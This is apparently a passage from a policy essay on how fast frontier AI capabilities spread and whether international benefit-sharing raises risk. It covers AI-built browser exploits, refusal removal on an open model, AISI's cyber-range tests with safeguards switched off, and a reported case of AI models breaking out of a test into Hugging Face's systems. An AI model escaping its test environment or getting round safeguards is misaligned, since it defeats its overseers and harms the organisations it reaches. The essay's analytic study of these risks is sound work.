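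Anthropic later compared the two models on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws that government testers had used. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference that small could easily be chance. If Z.ai published the weights on 28 August as scheduled, they came out 143 days, or just under five months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On 2 June, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many rivals to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

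This result comes from one benchmark, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in warnings about open competitors. Epoch AI's broader index of hacking tests puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, at about the level of those from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Defenders had nearly five months before an open model matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and they probably have longer before one matches its other abilities.

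Z.ai's two extra weeks gave defenders time, but its safety controls offered little protection after the model's release. Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's refusals while leaving most of its ordinary abilities intact.

### The days between a fix and an update

Attackers and defenders keep competing after the preparation time ends, because each new fix starts another, shorter contest. When developers publish a fix, they also show attackers where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until they receive the update.

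Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build Firefox attacks from such fixes for roughly $1,000 each, which shows how dangerous that interval has become. The attacks worked against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and each took the model 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). After the researchers alerted Mozilla, its 27 October version closed a flaw that the attacks relied on.

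Firefox should have been close to a best case for defenders. Its developers had used Mythos Preview since the spring and fixed a record number of bugs. Early access had helped them clear a backlog, but they still had to get each new fix to users before attackers could exploit the flaw. If an attacker needs two days to exploit a flaw and users take 45 days to update, those users are exposed for about six weeks. A developer that finds more flaws also publishes more fixes, so it has to deliver them faster.

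Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update slowly (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). This secrecy now protects them less, because a model may be able to work out the flaw from the fix.

The same researchers spent about $100,000 trying to do this to Chrome and failed. A stronger model might succeed, but the result suggests that good defences can still make an attack at least a hundred times as expensive. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* predicted that defenders could finally win "decisively". They still could, because developers can shorten the wait between publishing a fix and shipping it.

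For premise 3, these results suggest that the first months are the most dangerous, at least for software whose developers keep repairing it. Someone who stole Mythos Preview's weights in April could have exploited thousands of unfixed flaws. By September, many of the best-known programs had fewer old flaws left. In the earlier calculation, a head start accounted for the largest share of total harm when danger declined in this way.

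### Why biology is different

Protection against a new disease usually takes much longer to build than a software fix. Regulators approved the first covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Toner's list for biology includes vaccines that work against many strains, better detection of outbreaks, stocks of protective equipment, and screening of customers' orders by companies that make custom DNA. Most of these take years to put in place.

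A delay of five months is valuable if one of these measures is nearly ready, such as a law on DNA screening that takes effect in month four. If nothing is nearly ready, people are about as vulnerable in month six as in month one. Early access then doesn't reduce preparation, because nobody was preparing, and premise 3 looks more plausible.

The extra months of exposure still add risk. Suppose a capability creates a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills a million people. If it spreads five months earlier, the chance of an attack rises by about 0.4 percentage points, which adds roughly 4,000 expected deaths. That is only about 4% of the expected deaths over ten years, but few negotiators would consider it a small harm.

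It is uncertain whether current models create such a danger at all. Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some using AI models from mid-2025 and the rest using only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it, which is four people and five people respectively if the groups were about the same size.

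The trial therefore found no evidence that the models added to what novices could already find online. If today's models also give novices no more help than the internet does, sharing one early would add almost nothing to this risk, however long the lag. But so few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, and six points would nearly double the success rate. The models tested are also more than a year old, and people with laboratory training might get more out of them than novices do.

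In biology, safeguards on hosted models may protect people even when delay doesn't. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models on biology. A state that wants AI for medical research could instead use a hosted model that refuses the most dangerous requests.

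### Which recipients make the world safer

Sharing a model during the preparation time increases the number of people who could misuse or lose it. One leak of the weights can end that time for everyone. Suppose 50 organisations hold a copy, and each has a 0.1% chance per month of having it stolen. Over five months, the chance of at least one theft is 22%, rising to 63% with 200 organisations. If organisations use hosted access instead, a thief gets an account that the provider can close. By June, Anthropic had offered about 200 organisations hosted access to Mythos Preview, and the 150 newest had to meet its security requirements first.

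How much another defender adds depends on the software it looks after. A fix to Firefox protects everyone who installs it, whoever found the flaw. If ten governments scanned Firefox, they would mostly find the same flaws and send duplicate reports to developers who were already struggling to keep up. A recipient adds much more if it maintains software nobody else is checking, such as a national tax system, and employs people who can repair it.

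Anthropic's June expansion partly followed this reasoning. The new organisations were in more than 15 countries, and many of them ran power, water or health services or supplied software to governments. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Selecting organisations by the number of people an attack could affect favours large suppliers and tends to leave out small states. Costa Rica has only about five million people, but its government declared a national emergency in 2022 because of a ransomware campaign, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment. An agreement could cover countries like this that a company's own priorities leave out.

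Defenders may need other help more than the newest model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, but observe that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues that leading companies have strong reasons of their own to adopt AI for defence, while critical organisations with weak security need support, and that defenders often adopt new tools later than attackers do. Negotiators could judge who would make good use of early access by using measures such as those in the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which covers how vulnerable a society is and how well it can cope and adapt.

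### What governments received in 2026

Britain received early access to Claude Mythos Preview for testing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in attacks that take many steps. The institute published its results, so other governments can learn what is coming and prepare for it without holding the model themselves.

Many foreign users learned in June how easily they could lose access to American AI models. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Reports suggest that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June, the department exempted certain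 trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and international access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

Providers can cut off hosted access to stop misuse, but this also makes it a poor basis for national defence. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. Since the order to suspend access came from Washington, a promise from Anthropic alone would not have helped. An agreement could commit the provider's government to publish the grounds for suspension and to exempt vetted defenders from the start.

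A government that asks for a model to defend itself may also want it for attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. An agency that finds a flaw in a foreign phone system can report it or keep it for spying. An agreement could require recipients to report every serious flaw to the software's maintainer within a few days, and the provider could check its logs for flaws that the recipient hadn't reported. The provider would have no logs to check if the recipient ran the model on its own computers.

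The case for wider access gets stronger as open models catch up. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe objected that attackers could run a nearly leading model in secret while defenders were denied the best one. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into its systems. Restricting access to a small group protected many people in April, when no open model came near Mythos Preview, but by September, excluding a competent hospital security team from hosted access protected far fewer. In October, Anthropic opened its strongest models to qualifying security professionals through three tiers of vetted access.

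An agreement could widen access in the same order. All members would get warnings, fixes and money for repairs immediately. Organisations that maintain critical software would get monitored access to a hosted model early in the preparation time, and other vetted defenders could get it as open models approached the hosted model's level. Members would not receive the weights until an open model had matched the hosted model on the dangerous tasks.

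## Whether a lead of months can decide a contest between states

Repairing a hospital's software makes it safer from every criminal, including those with the newest model. But what one rival state can do to another depends on the gap between their capabilities, which can persist however much both improve. For rival states, premise 3 (that having a capability earlier adds little harm) depends on whether a state a few months ahead could do something its rival can't undo.

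In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. He meant technological and other advantages sufficient for their holder to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). A better air force doesn't give a state such an advantage if others can still defend themselves or strike back.

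The argument that a short lead could produce a decisive advantage has three steps.

1. AI speeds up research on AI.
2. A small lead in time therefore grows into a large lead in capability.
3. The leader turns that capability into power before the follower arrives.

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), an influential version of this argument, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be extremely valuable to democracies. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". A lead could also matter a great deal without leading to world domination, for instance by letting one state read another's military communications.

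### How much capability a lag represents

If a measure of capability doubles every D months, a follower that is L months behind trails by a factor of 2^(L/D). The usual measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. UK AISI calculates from METR's results that it has doubled every 4.2 months on software tasks since late 2024.

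| Lag | Factor if capability doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | 11 |

The result is sensitive to the doubling time, and estimates of it have changed quickly. AISI's estimate for hacking tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than the faster trend predicted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that this could be a new trend or a single jump.

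None of these factors measures a state's power. A model that can do a 16-hour programming task is not eight times as useful to an army as one that can do a two-hour task. An engineer may be able to split the long task into eight short ones, and both models may be bad at running a supply line. A state's power also depends on how many copies of a model it can run, and on its factories, soldiers and allies.

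Measuring by task length can also understate an advantage. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on a general index, but it never took full control of a browser in a test where the best American models did so about half the time. If a state needs a particular capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, and its models fall just short, it may be unable to do the job at all.

### The Zero Energy test

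AISI's results from December 2026 show how suddenly such a capability can appear. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's hardest simulated network to date, Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the network AISI had used for Kimi K3, it has strong security controls and no planted route to the goal. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete way through, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

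The model starts on a machine with network access, but it has no login details. It has to recover the scrambled form of the password of the research systems' administrator, which would give it control of those systems. AISI told the models only this goal, and observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

| OpenAI model | Release | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
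|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. About two months separate a model that always failed the simulation from one that always succeeded. A state two months behind would have had no comparable model for this task.

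The result of any pass-or-fail test has to change from fail to pass between some pair of successive models, so the change alone doesn't prove that progress was unusually fast. But AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI also regards the results as a minimum estimate of what these models can do.

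Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and it ran automated protection but had no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' defences against password theft was off, and the software updates dated from before September. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems from the start.

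In September, the security company Irregular judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded. The model was also hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, at 52% against 51%. A spy agency needs to avoid detection, which AISI's test could not measure because nobody was watching its network for intruders.

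OpenAI classes both Astra models as "Critical" for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. The NCSC's deputy technology chief thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British organisations' networks on their own. He expects open models to reach the same level during 2027, so any advantage based on this capability alone may last only months.

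### Whether the lead grows

If two states follow the same path some months apart, the gap in capability between them equals the leader's growth over those months. At a constant growth rate, the leader stays ahead by the same factor. That factor increases only if growth speeds up.

Suppose a follower is seven months behind the leader, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After seven months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 3.5. After ten doublings, in month 26, the follower is still seven months behind, but the leader is ahead by a factor of more than 14. Step 2 of the argument requires this kind of acceleration.

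Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI research would accelerate without any extra people or chips. In their basic model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps researchers find still better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which researchers improve them, and C the capability of the AI. Progress accelerates by itself if

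ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term, the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, is usually well below one because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. The second term is the feedback through AI. If the two terms add up to exactly one, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If they add up to less than one, growth slows unless companies keep adding researchers or chips.

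Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration of AI progress would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call the calculation rough and think the gain has been rising.

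In May 2026, open models trailed the best closed ones by about eight points, or four months. Even if each additional point raised research output by only 9%, a developer with AI eight points better would get about twice as much research done with the same people and chips. The benefit would be smaller if the follower could rent the leader's models for its own research.

Several bottlenecks could weaken the feedback. Researchers have to test ideas on chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, with the rest going on experiments. If experiments have to wait for chips, more ideas may not speed up research much. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. AI might therefore speed up progress only until the remaining problems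 are ones that people have to solve themselves.

Progress may also be narrow. AI could become excellent at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check each result, while improving much less at other work. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about economic output, but it also applies to military planning, since officers can't test a war plan thousands of times a day against a real enemy.

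Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, is more convinced that the feedback is already strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He can see inside a leading developer, while Cunningham and colleagues have to ask companies to publish basic figures, such as how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances AI produces. The two accounts are compatible, because AI can speed up research considerably while the feedback still depends on a growing supply of chips.

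Fast progress is poor evidence on whether a lead of months can decide a contest between states. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "reproduction number", which is above one if improvements compound from one development cycle to the next and below one if their effects fade. In its model, progress can be rapid even when the number is below one, for example because of heavy investment. The number can also rise above one before anyone notices an acceleration. A state therefore can't be sure that a four-month lead will be worth the same factor next year.

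### Turning capability into power

Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument if power means a larger economy or a better-equipped army. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects depend on how fast people and organisations change, and that they change much more slowly than models improve. Companies have to turn a new method into products, and customers then have to reorganise their work around those products. Electric power took about forty years to transform factories, because owners gained little until they redesigned the buildings and the work inside them. On this view, a seven-month lead disappears long before most of the economy has put the better models to use.

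Amodei also expects a delay between AI becoming capable and its effects on the economy. Fortune (2026) reports that in January he predicted AI as capable as humans within two years, but thought it would displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five, because it would take time to spread through society.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reaches a similar conclusion from historical contests that took decades in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that states rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, and that inventing it first matters less. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine-based manufacturing, helped by its many practically trained engineers. A century later, Japan's strength in electronics led many people to expect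 it to overtake the United States, but the United States used computers more widely.

If Ding is right that a state's strength comes from its ability to use a technology widely, a rival may gain more from training programmes and digital infrastructure than from seeing a frontier model seven months early. This complicates the case for benefit sharing, because the forms of sharing that add least to the risk of misuse could shift the balance of power most, though slowly enough for other states to respond.

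The American nuclear monopoly is the closest precedent for a short lead in a decisive weapon. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union in August 1949. In those four years, the United States did not come close to dominating the world, and the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. American leaders had few bombs (roughly nine in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948), faced a very large Soviet army, and were unwilling to start another world war.

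American officials also overestimated their lead. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Soviet spies in the American programme had helped shorten the lag. A state that counts on a seven-month lead in AI could make the same mistake if its rival has secretly stolen model weights.

But an atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design the next one, and producing the uranium or plutonium for each bomb took months of industrial work. AI may speed up its own development, and a state with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model on the day training finishes. The atomic monopoly is therefore good evidence that leaders may be unable or unwilling to exploit a lead, but weaker evidence about a lead that compounds.

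The slow-adoption argument is also less convincing for hacking, because a spy agency doesn't have to wait for hospitals and factories to reorganise. It can give a small team the newest model and a list of foreign networks. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive AI operations. Within a few months, such a team might steal weapons designs or gain hidden access to a rival's communications systems, which the rival might fail to remove even after catching up in AI.

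A state that breaks into a rival's computer systems is still far from dominating it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks people who fear a Chinese lead to specify which capabilities they mean, how large the lead is and how long it would last. He also asks how a slightly better model would overcome differences in manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. A state that shut down its rival's power grid would still face that rival's army and, if the rival were a great power, its nuclear weapons.

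Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, take the danger of superintelligence far more seriously than Bauschard does, but they too treat turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as an unsolved problem for any national project. Their institute, MIRI, favours an international halt to frontier development. They also discuss a world in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. A rival that believes it is about to lose permanently has a reason to attack the leader's data centres first, so even a lead that would never have proved decisive could provoke a war.

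If feedback is as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a lead of four to seven months is unlikely to bring domination, though it could bring important successes in espionage or sabotage. If the feedback passes the threshold, the leader's advantage will grow while the follower is still catching up, so past experience with slow adoption will be a much less reliable guide.

### Spending a lead on safety

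A leader can also use its lead to slow down. If it is seven months ahead, it can spend up to seven months testing and correcting a model before its rival catches up. Aschenbrenner thinks every month of lead matters partly because states in a close race would be afraid to pause. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that safety research takes time at each stage of development.

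Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used the time to make models behave as intended. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little about the problem from them. Today's models can deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers can study those failures directly.

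A year or two is longer than most of the measured lags, so a leader that slowed down alone would probably lose its lead before gaining that much time. Kumari reports that Amodei accepts this limit on how far democracies can slow down without China. *America First*, an online essay, argues that democracies may be able to slow down more than this limit suggests, since slowing American companies would probably also slow the foreign developers who learn from them. By the same reasoning, giving a rival the leader's latest model would use up time the leader might have spent on safety.

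*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models how a gap between teams competing to build the first powerful AI affects safety. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe. Care also slows the team, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

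Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes care s, the follower can win by taking slightly less care than s − Δ, and winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to the follower, where e is the fraction of a win's value that the follower loses if the leader wins instead. The follower prefers to overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't take more care than that without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

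If the enmity between the rivals, e, is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, it can set its level of care at 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If sharing cuts its lead to 0.1, it can set its level of care at only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. But an agreement may also make the rivals less hostile. If e falls to 0.1 at the same time, the leader can take full care. In this model, narrowing the gap raises the risk unless enmity falls enough to make up for it.

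Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This doesn't necessarily count against inspections, because the teams in their model can't make binding promises about safety, and inspectors who could verify such promises would change the conditions the model assumes.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two rivals that can trade safety for a better chance of winning. A state that is far behind may cut safety because it has no other hope of winning. Narrowing the gap can lower the risk by giving that state a reasonable chance without cutting safety, or raise it by making the leader less careful.

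Some invented figures illustrate both effects. Suppose a careful winner causes a disaster 5% of the time. A distant laggard has no chance of winning if it is careful. If it cuts corners, it has a 30% chance of winning, but its victory would cause a disaster half the time. The overall risk of disaster is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50%, or 18.5%. This gamble appeals to the laggard if it values a safe victory by its rival less than about half as much as a safe victory of its own.

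Suppose instead that sharing gives the laggard a 40% chance of winning if it stays careful, and cutting corners would raise that only to 50%. Cutting corners is then no longer worth the risk to the laggard, and if the leader stays careful too, the overall risk falls to 5%. But the leader may cut corners to restore its 70% chance of winning. If that raises the risk from its own victory to 30%, the overall risk is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 5%, or 22.5%, which is higher than before any sharing.

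Both models assume that whoever finishes first gains an enormous prize. If slow adoption makes a short lead far less valuable, states have less reason to cut corners. But states act on what they believe, so a president who thinks the winner in AI will win the wider contest between states may race even if Narayanan, Kapoor and Ding are right.

### Rivals and other recipients

The danger of losing a lead depends on which country catches up. Most of the countries that are meant to gain from benefit sharing can't compete at the frontier. If Ghana gets a model seven months early, the United States keeps the same lead over China unless the model also reaches China.

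For such a recipient, the argument about rivalry applies only to leaks. A rival might steal the weights, rent the recipient's chips or distill the model through the recipient's accounts. If each of 20 recipients has a 2% chance of letting a rival take the weights at the start, the chance of at least one theft is 33%. The leader would lose an average of about 2.3 months from a seven-month lead, but the actual loss would be either nothing, with a chance of about two in three, or all seven months. Giving recipients hosted access instead of the weights would largely avoid this risk.

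Some recipients could become rivals. A rich country with cheap electricity might compete at the frontier if an agreement gave it enough chips and unpublished training methods. Another might be unable to compete itself but be closely allied with a country that could. Negotiators would need to judge what each recipient could build with everything it received, and who else could use it.

The argument applies in full if the recipient is a rival that is party to the agreement. Giving China the weights of each new American model, for instance, would immediately eliminate the American lead in released models. Chinese developers could also use each model to speed up their own research. On the 9% estimate, gaining eight points of capability would double their research productivity, as long as they had enough chips for the experiments.

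Chips would add to that advantage for years. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the US Senate for Anthropic, said access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore supports cooperating with China on safety while keeping export controls. He also proposes legal limits on the speed of AI development, to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

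Refusing to share anything with a rival is also risky, because a rival that expects no share of the gains has more reason to attack or to gamble on an unsafe shortcut. Barnett and Scher suggest studying whether benefit sharing could help states move from threatening sabotage to a verified agreement. The leader could offer money, medical applications or methods for checking compliance. Sharing these would give up much less of the lead than sharing model weights or chips.

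A transfer that narrows the gap could still be worthwhile if the rival's restraint gained more time than the leader lost. A leader seven months ahead can slow down for at most seven months on its own. If it gave up four of those months in return for a verified slowdown that delayed critical capabilities by a year on both sides, it would have five more months for safety work than it could get alone. But its lead would then be only three months, so inspectors would have to discover any cheating by the rival within that time.

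## How an agreement changes the spread it is judged against

An agreement that slows the leading developers also slows everyone who learns from them, so the rest of the world gets each new capability later. The fourth premise of the argument that sharing adds little risk is that unaided spread continues as fast as before the agreement. But AI spreads through decisions by companies and governments about what to publish, what to sell and how well to guard the rest, and a serious agreement is meant to change those decisions.

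### The decisions behind the spread

In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks on its own initiative, which slowed the spread of a dangerous capability. The company writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training. According to a German news article, also titled *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), Z.ai let vetted security partners test the model first, and the weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August.

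ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Concordia helped Z.ai write its risk framework, so it is not a neutral observer, but a single counterexample would refute the claim.

The delay added only two weeks to the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, lengthening it from 129 days to 143. Suppose GLM-5.3 is as dangerous as Mythos Preview and the danger declines as e^(-t/6), as in the earlier illustration. A state that received Mythos Preview's weights in April would then do 54% of its ten-year harm before the open model arrived, compared with 51% if Z.ai hadn't waited.

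Z.ai could have waited much longer to release GLM-5.3's weights. By its own figures, the model was far ahead of Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, so other open developers might have needed months to match it at attacking browsers. Z.ai cannot undo the release now. The model's page shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and lists 37 compressed versions.

Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers used Flash to combine two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working attack. Building the attack took eight hours of model time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. Holding back a company's largest model achieves less if people can do part of the same job with a smaller one.

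Other developers have changed their minds about open release, in both directions. OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in stages over nine months of 2019 because it feared misuse. It then kept the weights of its later language models private until August 2025, when it released two open models called gpt-oss. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that closing American models would not keep them from China, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

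Companies also decide whether to explain their methods, as DeepSeek did with R1 but OpenAI did not with o1. They decide how hard to make distillation and how much to spend on protecting their weights from theft. Governments decide who may buy chips, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that someone can support controls on chips while opposing controls on software. The American AI Diffusion rule was similarly selective, covering chips and the weights of the strongest closed models but exempting published weights. A later government could drop that exemption but would have no power over a developer in Beijing.

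### If the agreement works

Suppose ten groups around the world would misuse a capability, each causing one unit of harm for every month it had the capability. If someone releases an open model in month 7, all ten groups have the capability for the remaining 113 months of a ten-year period and cause 1,130 units of harm. Now suppose a sharing clause also lets one of the groups, in a recipient country, get the capability at the start.

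| When the open model appears | Harm without the clause | Harm with the clause | Added by the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 7 | 1,130 | 1,137 | 7 (0.6% of the total) |
| Month 60 | 600 | 660 | 60 (9%) |
| Not within ten years | 0 | 120 | 120 (100%) |

If the agreement delays the open release from month 7 to month 60, the clause adds more than eight times as much harm. Its share of the total harm also rises, because the agreement has prevented so much of the other harm. That share rises more sharply when danger declines as e^(-t/6), from about 18% with a release in month 7 to almost 100% with a release in month 60.

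An advocate therefore can't argue both that an agreement will greatly slow proliferation and that its sharing clause is harmless because capability will spread within months. If the agreement does greatly slow proliferation, capability will take longer than that to spread without the sharing clause.

The clause can still be worth including. In the table, an agreement that delays the open release to month 60 and includes the clause cuts total harm from 1,130 units to 660. If states would refuse to sign without the clause, there would be no agreement without it, so including it prevents 470 units of harm. If states would sign anyway, including it adds 60 units of harm.

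Negotiators will usually be unsure which of these is true. If they think there is a 50% chance that states would sign without the clause, leaving it out gives an expected harm of 865 units, the average of 600 and 1,130, while including it gives 660. In this example, they should include the clause unless they are at least 89% confident that states would sign without it. They should still look for a less harmful inducement, since an offer that brought in the same states without giving anyone the capability early would leave the total at 600.

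### If the agreement leaves open release alone

When the open model still arrives in month 7, the clause adds only 7 units of harm out of 1,137. But the recipient also gains little, just seven months' use of something that would soon have been free, so it may be reluctant to accept years of inspections in return.

Standing access is a better offer, since the state stays seven months ahead while it remains a member. But a state that breaks the rules and loses its access falls back by only seven months. If it can do most of what it wants with last year's open models, the threat of expulsion won't deter it much.

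Such an agreement therefore has to offer things that don't spread by themselves, like money, electricity, local expertise and especially chips, which spread the slowest.

An agreement could also speed up the spread. If members stop publishing their best models, a developer outside the agreement can win users around the world by publishing its own. Negotiators would have to count the harm from those models against the agreement, along with the harm from any models that recipients' companies build from shared ones and then publish.

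### A halt on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows how much the lag before others catch up depends on who signs. MIRI's researchers estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The researchers want the halt to cover every country and to last for decades if necessary.

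The draft does not try to recall models that developers have already published, because "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". Instead, it would ban anyone from training an existing model further with more than 10^23 operations. In mid-2025, 50 to 100 existing models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for new models.

That rule might have stopped GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made by further training the base model of GLM-5.2. If that training used more than 10^23 operations, the draft would have prohibited the step that made GLM-5.3 so good at hacking, even though anyone could still have downloaded GLM-5.2.

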